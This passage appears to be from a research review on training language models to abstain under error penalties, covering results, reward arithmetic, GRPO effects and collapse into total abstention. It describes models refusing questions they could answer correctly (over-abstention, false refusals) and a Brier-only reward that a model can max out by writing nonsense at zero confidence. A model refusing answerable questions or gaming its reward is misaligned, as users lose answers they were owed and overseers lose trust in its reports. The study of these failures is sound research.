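| 0 | 88.5 | 11.4 | 0.1 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 31.9 | 21.9 | 46.2 |
| 2 | 85.8 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 15.9 | 5.2 | 78.9 |
| 5 | 81.8 | 5.2 | 13.0 | 6.3 | 0.9 | 92.8 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | – | – | 99.6 |

Each increase in the penalty reduced errors, but the accompanying loss of right answers varied. On MATH, a penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and reduced right answers by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 reduced errors by another 2.5 points and right answers by 19 points, which is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good. The medical model was initially right only half the time, and it lost far more right answers. At a penalty of 5, it made almost no errors but answered only 7% of the questions.

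These changes came from training rather than the wording of the prompt. Before the penalty training, telling the medical model that the penalty for an error was 5 points instead of 1 barely changed its abstention rate (5.9% against 6.6%). After training with those penalties, the rate was 93% with the 5-point penalty and 46% with the 1-point penalty. The higher abstention also carried over to MedQA, a different medical exam whose questions are typically ten times as long. The model trained with the 5-point penalty answered 5.6% of the MedQA questions and got 86% of those right.

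A developer who wants several levels of caution seems to need several models. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on MATH with a penalty that varied by question and appeared in the prompt. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points across the whole range, whereas the rates of the separately trained models spanned 34 points.

Very large penalties can also make a model decline every question, as happened on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically.

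### Whether the models decline the right questions

A model could make fewer errors just by declining questions at random. To check for this, Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions that each penalised model declined in at least half of its 16 attempts and looked at how well the unpenalised version, which almost never abstains, had answered them. This is close to forcing the penalised model to answer the questions it declined, except that the answers come from a different version of the model.

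On MATH, the model trained with a penalty of 1 declined 154 of 2,538 problems. The unpenalised version got 34% of these right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems. Judged by those answers, the model mostly declined problems it would have got wrong, but about a third of its refusals were false, meaning it could have answered correctly. With a penalty of 10, it declined 878 problems, of which the unpenalised version got 75% right. Most of these refusals were therefore false too, but they made sense under the penalty, because answering all 878 would have earned an average of 0.75 − 10 × 0.25, or about −1.7 points per problem.

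The study doesn't report AUROC, but its figures are enough for an estimate with Cacioli's formula for two-level signals. The signal is whether the penalised model declined the question, and the right and wrong answers are those of the unpenalised version:

| Test and penalty | Wrong answers on declined questions | Right answers on declined questions | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, λ = 1 | 35% | 2% | 0.66 |
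| MATH, λ = 10 | 74% | 29% | 0.72 |
| MedMCQA, λ = 1 | 60% | 36% | 0.62 |
| MedMCQA, λ = 5 | 99% | 90% | 0.55 |

Random abstention would give 0.5, so the refusals carry information about which answers would be wrong. The last figure is low partly because the model declined nearly every question, which leaves most pairs tied. All four figures compare different questions, so they may reflect only difficulty. They also don't show that training improved discrimination, because the unpenalised models may have had equally informative confidence without using it to decide when to abstain.

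On the logic puzzles, the model sometimes seemed to abstain because it was running out of time. In 59% of the 44 refusals the researchers read, it cited the time or effort the puzzle was taking. The researchers had prompted it to say "I don't know" if it couldn't reach a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Length is a reasonable sign of difficulty on a logic puzzle, but a question with a false premise can be short and seem easy.

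Every question in these experiments had an answer, so we can only guess at the effect on unanswerable ones. Wagner found that models' confidence was about as low for fabrications as for ordinary mistakes. If penalty training teaches a model to act on that confidence, it should abstain about as often when it would otherwise fabricate as when it would otherwise make a mistake. For the MATH model with a penalty of 1, that would be about a third of the time.

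### Comparison with an ordinary reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. Both versions gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but one gave 0 for "I don't know" and the other gave −1, as for any other reply that isn't right. The first is the three-valued reward with λ = 1. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on CRAG and three other sets, with documents from a search to help it. The average results, in percent, were:

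| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0.0 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The model trained with the two-valued reward gave the most right answers and almost never abstained. Compared with that model, TruthRL's error rate was 29 points lower and its rate of right answers was 8 points lower. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have lowered the rate of right answers by about 19 points, so TruthRL's abstention was selective. However, the 8-point drop is a net figure, and the researchers didn't count false refusals separately. The pattern was similar for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without search, where errors fell from 71% to 13% and right answers from 29% to 19%.

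Wei and colleagues also looked separately at the questions that almost no method could answer. TruthRL declined 84.5% of these and got the rest wrong, while models trained only for accuracy got nearly all of them wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that TruthRL recognises the limits of its knowledge. This is weaker evidence than the overall results, because a model that declined every question would score 100% on these questions.

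Changing the reward for abstaining moved the model in the direction that the threshold predicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

These figures are for CRAG alone. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best, but they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is the same as the training reward at that setting. If each abstention is worth half a point, the third model scores 51.6 and the second 49.2. The best setting therefore depends on how much the user values an abstention.

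Some of the questions may have been unanswerable, since the prompt tells the model to reply "invalid question" if a question rests on a false premise and "I don't know" only if it is unsure. But the study gives no separate results for false-premise questions, so it doesn't show whether the penalty helped the model find them. It also reports no AUROC. A chart groups the replies by the model's confidence and shows fewer errors after training even at high confidence, but part of that drop would come from abstaining more often.

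The quality of the grader also mattered. Wei and colleagues used a language model to judge whether an answer matched the key. When they replaced this grader with simple matching rules, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently, the trained model declined to answer 96% of the questions and got none right.

### Multiple choice and open questions

A model can learn to abstain from rewards only if it sometimes abstains during training. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran into this problem when they moved from multiple-choice questions to open ones. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a penalty of 1 for errors and various rewards for abstaining. On MedMCQA, where "I don't know" was a fifth option, the results in percent were:

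| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite right / wrong / declined | Qwen right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, neither model abstained. That fits the arithmetic, because a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time and already breaks even with abstaining. At the other end of the table, with a reward of 0.3, Granite declined every question, while Qwen still answered almost half of them correctly.

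Qwen's errors fell from 27% to 10% at that setting, but its right answers also fell, from 65% to 48%, so it lost about one right answer for every wrong one it avoided. Withdrawing answers at random would have removed more than two right answers for each wrong one, so its abstention was somewhat selective. At 0 it wasn't selective at all, since Qwen's right answers fell by about 10 points and it made as many errors as before. The test had only about 100 questions, so any of these percentages could be off by up to 10 points.

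On open MATH problems, Granite abstained only 0.03% of the time before training, even though the prompt allowed it. The model attempted each problem eight times, so only about one in 400 of these groups of attempts would have contained an abstention that training could reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25, the model got 66% right, up from 46%, and never abstained. Its error rate fell to 34% only because it had become better at mathematics.

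Jha and colleagues first taught the model to abstain by fine-tuning it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this model got 35% right and 26% wrong, and declined 39%. They count this as a success because, compared with the untrained model, errors fell by half and right answers by about 10 points. But compared with the model that never abstained, right answers fell by 31 points and errors by only 8. Declining 39% of the problems at random would have lost fewer right answers and avoided more errors. Replacing answers at random teaches a model to abstain without regard to the question, and the reinforcement learning didn't correct this.

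Choosing the examples more carefully didn't help. When Jha and colleagues replaced only the answers to questions that the model had got wrong with "I don't know", it got 21% right and 34% wrong. They suspect that "I don't know" had become too common in the examples, at about 60%. They used no unanswerable questions and report only rates, so false refusals show up only as a loss of right answers.

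### A different reward for each question

Zhang and colleagues' own method for search agents, AWA-RL, sets the reward for abstaining question by question. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, so answering pays if the chance of being right is higher than the reward for abstaining. The researchers first estimate how often the model gets each training question right, p, and then set that reward to

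r = 1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that they call the "courage" factor. With γ = 0.2, a question that the model gets right half the time has an abstention reward of 0.13, and one that it gets right a tenth of the time has a reward of 0.37. At that setting, answering pays on questions with a chance above roughly 25%. A fixed reward of 0.25 would have the same threshold, but the varying reward makes the better choice more clearly better on both easy and hard questions. During training, the method also lowers the reward if the model abstains more often than the estimates predict, and raises it if the model abstains too little.

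They compared this with a fixed reward, starting from the version of the model that they had first fine-tuned on successful searches. The average results on the three tests, in percent, were:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2 | 43.6 | 1.2 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8 | 27.3 | 23.9 |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9 | 27.9 | 19.2 |

The fixed reward and AWA-RL both reduced errors by about 16 points. The fixed reward also reduced right answers by 6.4 points, compared with 2.3 for AWA-RL, so the model trained with AWA-RL declined fewer questions that it could have answered. The comparison slightly favors AWA-RL, because 0.2 was the courage factor with the best results on these same tests. Without the initial fine-tuning, a fixed reward of just 0.05 made the model refuse 99.9% of the questions. *BAPO* (2026), another method for search agents, guards against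 this by suspending the reward for "I don't know" early in training, so that the model can't use it as a shortcut.

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed training questions the model always got wrong. The model therefore learned to abstain on questions it could sometimes answer, and the tests didn't include any it should always decline. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and refusal rates, but not AUROC or a direct count of false refusals.

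### Teaching abstention by example

Models can also learn to abstain without a penalty, through supervised fine-tuning on "I don't know" examples. Wei and colleagues compared TruthRL with one such method, R-Tuning, which trained Llama to say "I don't know" to the training questions it never got right in 256 attempts. On CRAG with search, the R-Tuning model answered 33% of questions wrongly, compared with 19% for TruthRL. Neither method had trained on school mathematics, where Llama solved 83% of problems before training and 85% after TruthRL. After R-Tuning it solved 2% and declined 91%, including nearly all the problems it could solve before.

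Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, train a model to abstain on only part of an answer. The pretrained model first drafts a reply, which the researchers split into separate facts or reasoning steps. A larger model with access to the correct answer then looks for errors. The researchers delete false statements from biographies. They cut mathematical solutions at the first wrong step and write "Unsure from here". They then train the model on the edited replies, so it learns to produce only what it could already get right.

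HALT has no penalty for wrong answers, but developers can still adjust how cautious it makes the model. The researchers generate five drafts for each question and choose one by its accuracy. Training on a less accurate draft, which has more removed in editing, makes the model more cautious. They trained Llama3-70B on biographies, mathematics, medicine and programming together. In the most cautious setting, 87% of its statements and steps were correct, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. But it supplied only 25% of the content that a full answer needed, about half as much as after standard fine-tuning.

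Unlike the reinforcement learning studies, this one included a control for indiscriminate abstention. The researchers trained another model on replies shortened to the same average length by cutting off the ends at random. HALT balanced correctness and completeness better than this control in most tests, so its gains came from leaving out the right material and not just from saying less. The researchers also measured completeness against what the pretrained model could get right. This shows how much correct material the trained model withheld, so it comes close to counting false refusals. They didn't compute AUROC or test unanswerable questions.

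## When does a penalty teach a model to stop answering altogether?

Large penalties have made several models decline every question, including ones they could answer. Yet a model earns more reward by answering than by declining whenever its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show why step-by-step training on this reward can still end in total abstention, which they call collapse.

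### How the switch gets stuck

Che and colleagues start with a simplified model that decides whether to answer before it writes anything. A number v acts as a switch, and the chance of answering is

σ(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)).

The model answers with probability σ(v), which is 50% when v is 0 and approaches 0% as v falls far below 0. A right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −λ, and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a chance c of being right, answering scores m = c − λ(1 − c) on average, so the model's average score is σ(v) × m.

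Reinforcement learning moves v in small steps, in whichever direction raises the score. The size of a step depends on how fast the score changes as v changes, which is

σ′(v) × m, where σ′(v) = σ(v) × (1 − σ(v)).

The factor σ′(v) is largest when the model answers half the time and shrinks towards 0 as answers become rare. A model that answers once in 10,000 attempts gets almost no feedback on its answers, so training hardly moves the switch.

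Developers usually add a safeguard against drifting too far from the original model. They subtract a cost, β × KL, where KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the original's, and β sets the strength of the safeguard. If the switch started at v₀, this divergence changes at the rate

d KL / dv = σ′(v) × (v − v₀).

The part v − v₀ acts like a spring that pulls harder the further the switch moves. But it is multiplied by the same shrinking factor as the reward, so the total push on the switch is

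σ′(v) × [m − β(v − v₀)].

For a model that starts at v₀ = 2, the spring's pull at different positions, before multiplying by β, is:

| Switch v | Chance of answering | Factor σ′(v) | Pull towards the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 0 |
| −2 | 12% | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| −5 | 0.7% | 0.0066 | 0.047 |
| −10 | 0.005% | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

When the switch is at −10, it is three times as far from its starting point as when it is at −2, but the pull back is about 770 times weaker.

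The safeguard is also easy to override. For this model, the divergence at total abstention is only about 2.1, and typical values of β are between 0.001 and 0.05, so the safeguard subtracts at most about 0.1 points per question for never answering. Standard training measures the divergence in a direction that allows the model to stop answering altogether. If developers measured it in the opposite direction, the deduction would grow without limit as answers disappeared, and the model would keep answering at least occasionally.

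### What a collapse requires

A weak safeguard causes a collapse only if something first pushes the switch towards abstention. In the setting that Che and colleagues analyse, collapse requires three conditions, all of which must hold at once.

A penalty of λ for wrong answers can teach a model to stop answering altogether only if answering every question would lose score on average. This happens when the model's average accuracy on the training questions is below λ/(1 + λ). In one simulation, the model had an average accuracy of 55%. With a penalty of 1, where the threshold is 50%, it kept answering. With a penalty of 4.5, where the threshold is 82%, it answered nothing, although in the most favorable case the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions.

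The model's decision to answer must also depend on one internal signal that all questions share and that can vary only within a fixed range. Lowering the chance of answering hard questions then lowers it for easy ones too. If each question had its own signal, training would teach the model to stop answering the hard questions and keep answering the easy ones.

Finally, abstention must be a discrete action, meaning the model either answers and gets a score for the answer, or abstains and gets 0. This 0 is the same whether the model would have been right or wrong, so it provides no information about which questions were worth answering.

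Adding unanswerable questions to the training set lowers the average score for answering, because every answer to them is wrong. If a model gets 95% of answerable questions right and trains with a penalty of 4.5 for each wrong answer, answering everything would give a negative average score once more than about 14% of the training questions were unanswerable.

On any given set of questions, a penalty is less likely to teach a stronger model to stop answering. Most models on the first AA-Omniscience leaderboard had negative net scores, and Che and colleagues argue that training them on such questions with a penalty of 1 would initially push them towards abstention. Claude Fable 5.2 now gets 79% of the questions right, so answering all of them would score worse than abstaining only if the penalty were above about 3.8.

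### Why the reward rises as answers disappear

Suppose that a training set has 80 hard questions, which the model gets right 25% of the time, and 20 easy ones, which it gets right 95% of the time. With a penalty of 4.5, answering a hard question scores −3.125 on average and answering an easy one scores 0.725. The average score per question is then:

| Behavior | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answers everything | −2.36 |
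| Answers a random 10% | −0.24 |
| Answers a random 1% | −0.02 |
| Never answers | 0 |
| Answers only the easy questions | 0.15 |

As the model stops answering, its score climbs from −2.36 towards 0. A developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement, even though the model gives fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones. The best policy scores 0.15 more than total abstention, so the two are hard to tell apart on a graph that starts at −2.36.

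Che and colleagues prove that under their conditions the remaining loss shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to training time, and the curve flattens just below 0. To tell whether the model is learning to abstain selectively, the developer has to track its coverage on questions it is known to be able to answer.

### How GRPO changes the penalty

GRPO compares each response's reward with the average for its group, and the standard version then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps training steps a similar size across tasks, but it can also cancel the penalty the developer chose.

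Take a group of eight attempts at one question, with seven abstentions and one answer, and a penalty of 4.5. A right answer gives an average reward of 1/8 and a wrong one gives −4.5/8. Training then credits the answer with:

| The one answer is | Reward | After subtracting the average | After also dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0.875 | 2.65 |
| Wrong | −4.5 | −3.94 | −2.65 |

A wrong answer has a larger reward in absolute terms, but it increases the group's spread by the same proportion. Dividing by the spread therefore gives 2.65 or −2.65 whatever the penalty, as if λ were 1.

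If the answer has a chance c of being right, its average credit after dividing is

2.65 × c − 2.65 × (1 − c) = 2.65 × (2c − 1),

which is positive when c is above 50%. The intended threshold was 4.5/5.5, or 82%. An answer with a 70% chance of being right should lose 0.65 points on average, so the model should abstain, but the training reinforces the answer. On questions with a chance between 50% and 82%, GRPO therefore encourages errors that the penalty was supposed to prevent.

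This happens only when answers are so rare that a group seldom contains more than one. When the model answers more often, the division changes how fast the model trains but leaves the threshold at 82%. On the questions in between, training therefore pushes the model to answer more when answers are rare and less when they are common. The model tends to settle at roughly one answer per group, so the number of attempts in a group determines how often it abstains on these questions.

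Che and colleagues confirmed the effect by training a switch with four adjustable numbers on top of a fixed Qwen model. When answers were rare, penalties of 1, 4 and 9 all produced the same push. Their experiments on full models used a method without GRPO's division, so they don't test whether GRPO shifts the threshold in full models.

Dividing by the spread can also magnify a small reward for abstaining. If seven attempts are wrong and earn 0, and one abstention earns 0.05, the abstention gets a credit of 2.65, the same as if it had earned 1. This may help explain why a fixed reward of 0.05 made Zhang and colleagues' search agent refuse almost every question, if their training used the standard division by the spread.

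*TIAR* (2026) reports that, as a side effect, the abstention reward also changes the average and spread used to judge the correct answers in the group. Making this reward depend on each question's difficulty, instead of fixing it at 0, lowered accuracy by 0.76% and raised a combined measure of abstention quality by only 0.15%.

### Collapse in real language models

To test the theory, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions with a penalty of 4.5. About 80% of the questions were hard (the model got them right 15% to 35% of the time), and the rest were easy (right at least 90% of the time). The first token of every reply had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact chance of answering from the model's output probabilities.

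The researchers tested the model on 500 easy questions held out of training. Before training, its median chance of answering was 1.000. Within ten training steps it was at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. When the researchers forced the model to answer the same questions, it still got 94% to 97% right, so nearly all its abstentions were false refusals of questions it could answer correctly.

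As a control, the researchers trained the model on the same questions with the same random choices, but removed the reward signal from the hard questions and kept the safeguard that ties the model to its original version. The median chance of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the pressure to decline hard questions had caused the collapse. At the end of training, the reward's push on the collapsed models was 0 and the safeguard's pull was below 0.0000000002, while the reward's push on the control was still 108.

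A single run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B ended differently, with a partial recovery. Even before training, this model answered only about half of the easy questions when it could refuse. During training, its median chance of answering fell to about 0.0001 and stayed there for roughly 6,000 steps. It recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943 and was back at 1.0 by the end. The average was still only 0.65, so many easy questions remained unanswered. The theory predicts such late recoveries because the switch can slowly learn to favor the easy questions, but a developer would probably have stopped training long before then.

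All these results come from one model family, short questions and training sets chosen so that answering everything would lose points. The experiments cover ordinary language models, in which the same internal numbers control both whether the model answers and what it says, but the proofs don't fully cover such models. Che and colleagues didn't test refusals written in free text, where the model can reason before deciding.

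### An independent test with written refusals

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, found the same kind of collapse without a forced first token. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school word problems and let it write either a number or "I don't know" at the end of its reply. They used GRPO without the division. The model initially got about 70% of its answers right, so answering everything would lose score at any penalty above 2.34. After 100 steps, the results were:

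| Penalty λ | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Share of problems answered |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 37% | 97–99% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 97% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 94% |
| 9.4 | 90% | 1% or less |

At the highest penalty, both runs declined even the problems the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At the lower penalties, the model still answered most of the problems it should have declined. It mostly changed its behavior on all the problems together, as expected under the shared-signal condition, rather than learning a separate decision for each one.

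The run with a penalty of 2.9 was slightly selective. It declined 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. Its accuracy started below the required level but rose past 75% within 40 steps, while the model was still answering. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 77% to 80% before the model stopped answering. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race in which a model avoids collapse if its accuracy reaches the required level before it stops answering.

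They also tested the idea on logic tasks with the roles reversed. An unproved claim earned the guaranteed reward, while an honest answer earned a reward only if a program accepted its proof. In a control, honest answers were rewarded at random, with the same average reward as at the start, so getting better at proofs did not increase it. Among nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, the model kept giving honest answers in five runs with the real check and in none with the random reward.

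### Recoveries and other collapses

The race may explain a pattern in Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzle experiments. Their model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80 but only 10% by step 300, while it kept declining over 95% of the harder ones. The model trained with a penalty of 20 never recovered. Mohamadi and colleagues interpret the temporary rise as the first model learning where to abstain, and its recovery shows that early over-abstention needn't be permanent. Stopping its training at step 80, however, would have left a model that declined nearly everything.

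The condition on average score also fits the experiments of Jha and colleagues. At a setting that required 65% accuracy, Granite declined every question, while Qwen still answered most of them. Before training, 48% of Granite's answers were right, compared with about 71% of Qwen's.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found collapse in a task without language. A small network could earn a reward of 1 for reaching the end of a maze or a smaller reward for retreating to an easily reached safe square. When the smaller reward was 0.1, a version of policy training without the division used in standard GRPO almost never led the network to retreat. At every value they tried from 0.3 upwards, the network soon retreated every time. Standard GRPO also collapsed at 0.4. The researchers proved that the reward's effect on training weakens as any one outcome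 approaches certainty. An entropy bonus, which rewards varied behavior, didn't help. Che and colleagues' theory would predict this, because the bonus's effect also weakens.

Bottman and Oblomkov cite further reports of excessive abstention. KARL, a method for training abstention, uses a separate exploration stage because a fixed three-valued reward made the model abstain too much from early on. In another study, training with GRPO led a model to answer "Unknown" to every question on one of two deduction tasks.

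### Why TruthRL kept answering

TruthRL used GRPO with the same kind of reward, yet its models kept answering many questions. Che and colleagues note that it used a penalty of 1, so the division had no penalty to distort. They also suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that answering everything earned more reward, especially since search results helped the model. They warn that a model can be collapsing even while its reward rises.

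The suggestion about easy questions is hard to reconcile with Wei and colleagues' results without search. A Qwen model that didn't abstain got only 29% of the test questions right, well below the 50% needed to break even with a penalty of 1. If the training questions were similarly hard, answering everything would have lost points overall. Yet TruthRL's version answered about a third of the questions.

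A more likely explanation is that whether TruthRL's model abstained didn't depend on one signal shared across all questions. As training went on, the model abstained more overall but less often in groups that contained at least one right answer. A single shared signal couldn't easily produce both changes. The model also wrote its refusals as ordinary text, but so did the one that collapsed on school word problems, so free text alone doesn't prevent collapse.

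### Keeping the model answering

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous rewards and making them stricter once the model has improved. On one of their logic tasks, models trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. With the stricter reward from the start, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% and only partly recovered. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small penalty and raise it after the model's accuracy passes the new threshold, but they haven't tested this.

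Arora and colleagues change what the training maximises. They give a right answer 1, an abstention c and an error 0, but instead of the average reward they maximise

(1 − c) × log(chance of a right answer) + c × log(chance of no error).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches 0, so the push towards right answers doesn't fade when the model almost always abstains. But the model must still produce an occasional right answer for training to reinforce. Compared with ordinary training, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Withholding answers at random to get the same reduction in errors would have removed nearly nine tenths of the right answers too, so the model was abstaining selectively.

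Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question with a stated confidence, and applying the abstention threshold only when people use the model.

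## Can a model be trained to state a confidence that tracks correctness?

If a model states a confidence, such as 0.7, with every answer, its reward can depend on both the answer and the confidence. An app can then abstain by hiding every answer whose confidence is below λ/(1 + λ), where λ is the error penalty that suits its users.

Che and colleagues recommend this arrangement because it avoids a separate decision about whether to answer, which can get stuck on abstaining. In their simplified model, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states a confidence c, a reward based on the Brier score changes c at a rate of 2(p − c). A model that states 0 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore raises its confidence at a rate of 1.2, whereas a model that has stopped answering gets almost no training signal to start again. In their experiments with language models,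 this kind of training improved coverage, accuracy and calibration together.

It also makes false refusals easy to count. The model writes an answer even when the app hides it, so a developer can grade the hidden answers and count the correct ones.

### Why the Brier score alone rewards wrong answers

A *proper scoring rule* is a reward for stated confidence that is highest on average when the model states its true chance of being right. The Brier score becomes one with a minus sign in front, −(c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

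−p × (1 − c)² − (1 − p) × c²,

which is highest at c = p, where it equals −p(1 − p). The rule encourages an honest confidence, but it also gives the model a reason to change p. Adding 1 for each right answer removes that reason. The average reward becomes 2pc − c², which is still highest at c = p, but there it equals p²:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | With 1 added for a right answer |
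|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.19 | 0.06 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% | −0.19 | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

If the Brier score is the only reward, a model can get 0, the highest possible reward, by writing nonsense and stating a confidence of 0. An honest attempt gets less unless the model is certain to be right. Training in small steps leads to nonsense most easily when p, the model's chance of being right, is below 50%, because the reward then rises as p falls. With the combined reward, nonsense still gets 0, but an honest attempt gets p² on average, which is never lower.

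Averaged over a test, the combined reward is accuracy minus the Brier score. Of the three hypothetical models with 60% accuracy from the section on AUROC, the overconfident Model O would receive 0.257, the uniformly hedging Model H 0.36, and Model T, whose confidence partly tracks correctness, 0.40. The reward favors T over H, but only by 0.04, compared with the 0.10 gain from O to H, so a model could get most of the improvement from O to T by learning to hedge on everything.

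### What the combined reward achieved

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained models with the combined reward and called the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons, answers, writes an analysis of its uncertainty and then states its confidence as a number. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs mixed with irrelevant ones. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions to vary the level of uncertainty.

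For comparison, they trained another copy with a reward for right answers only. They also trained a separate model of the same size to judge that copy's answers. The results on HotpotQA and on six other tests, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics, were:

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
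| Right answers only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right answers only, separate judge | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The model trained only for right answers had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, the values a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR lowered the Brier score to 0.21. A constant confidence of 0.62 would have lowered it to about 0.24, so most of the improvement could have come from uniform hedging. But uniform hedging would not have raised AUROC, which went from 0.50 to 0.69. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

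On the other tests, AUROC hardly fell, but ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model's ranking of its answers by confidence carried over to new subjects much better than its stated confidence values did. An app that relied on a fixed threshold would therefore need newly graded answers from each new subject to adjust it.

Training on mathematics gave a less favorable picture. Damani and colleagues used 15,000 problems from a collection called Big-Math and tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and five other datasets:

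| Method | Mathematics accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Other tests accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Right answers only, separate judge | 72.9% | 0.78 | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| RLCR after fine-tuning on examples | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

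Here the separate judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than RLCR did on mathematics. RLCR caught up only after fine-tuning on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The fine-tuned version also had the best AUROC and ECE outside mathematics, but it answered nearly 9% fewer of those non-mathematics questions correctly than the model trained only for right answers. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning caused the model to lose some of its knowledge.

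The written analysis accounts for little of the improvement on HotpotQA. When the RLCR model was told to skip the analysis, its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.09 and its replies were less than half as long. The model trained only for right answers had an ECE of 0.37, which fell only to 0.34 when it was asked to write an analysis, so prompting a model to consider its uncertainty is a poor substitute for the reward.

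A model's confidence levels should also be consistent with one another. If only one answer can be right, the confidences a model gives to different answers across repeated attempts should add up to at most 1. On HotpotQA, the sums for the model trained with RLCR clustered around 1. On other datasets they often exceeded 1, although by less than the sums for the model trained only for right answers, so a user who asked twice could still get two contradictory answers, both with high confidence.

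### One model for every error penalty

The combined reward can also be derived from error penalties. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) wanted one model that would adapt to any threshold t a user chose. They first drew a random threshold for each training question, stated it in the prompt, and subtracted t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained this way on mathematics, refused about equally often at every threshold. It refused too much even at a threshold of 0, where wrong answers carried no penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues' model with a variable penalty had a similar weakness, though it responded slightly to the penalty.

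Wu and colleagues then had the model state its confidence and applied the threshold afterwards. To reward it, they imagined every possible user at once. Suppose that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 2t − 1, so that answering pays only above a chance of t. An answer with confidence c reaches every user whose threshold is at most c, and the other users get an abstention. If thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward for a right answer is

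c × 1 + (average of 2t − 1 over the users above c) × (1 − c) = 2c − c²,

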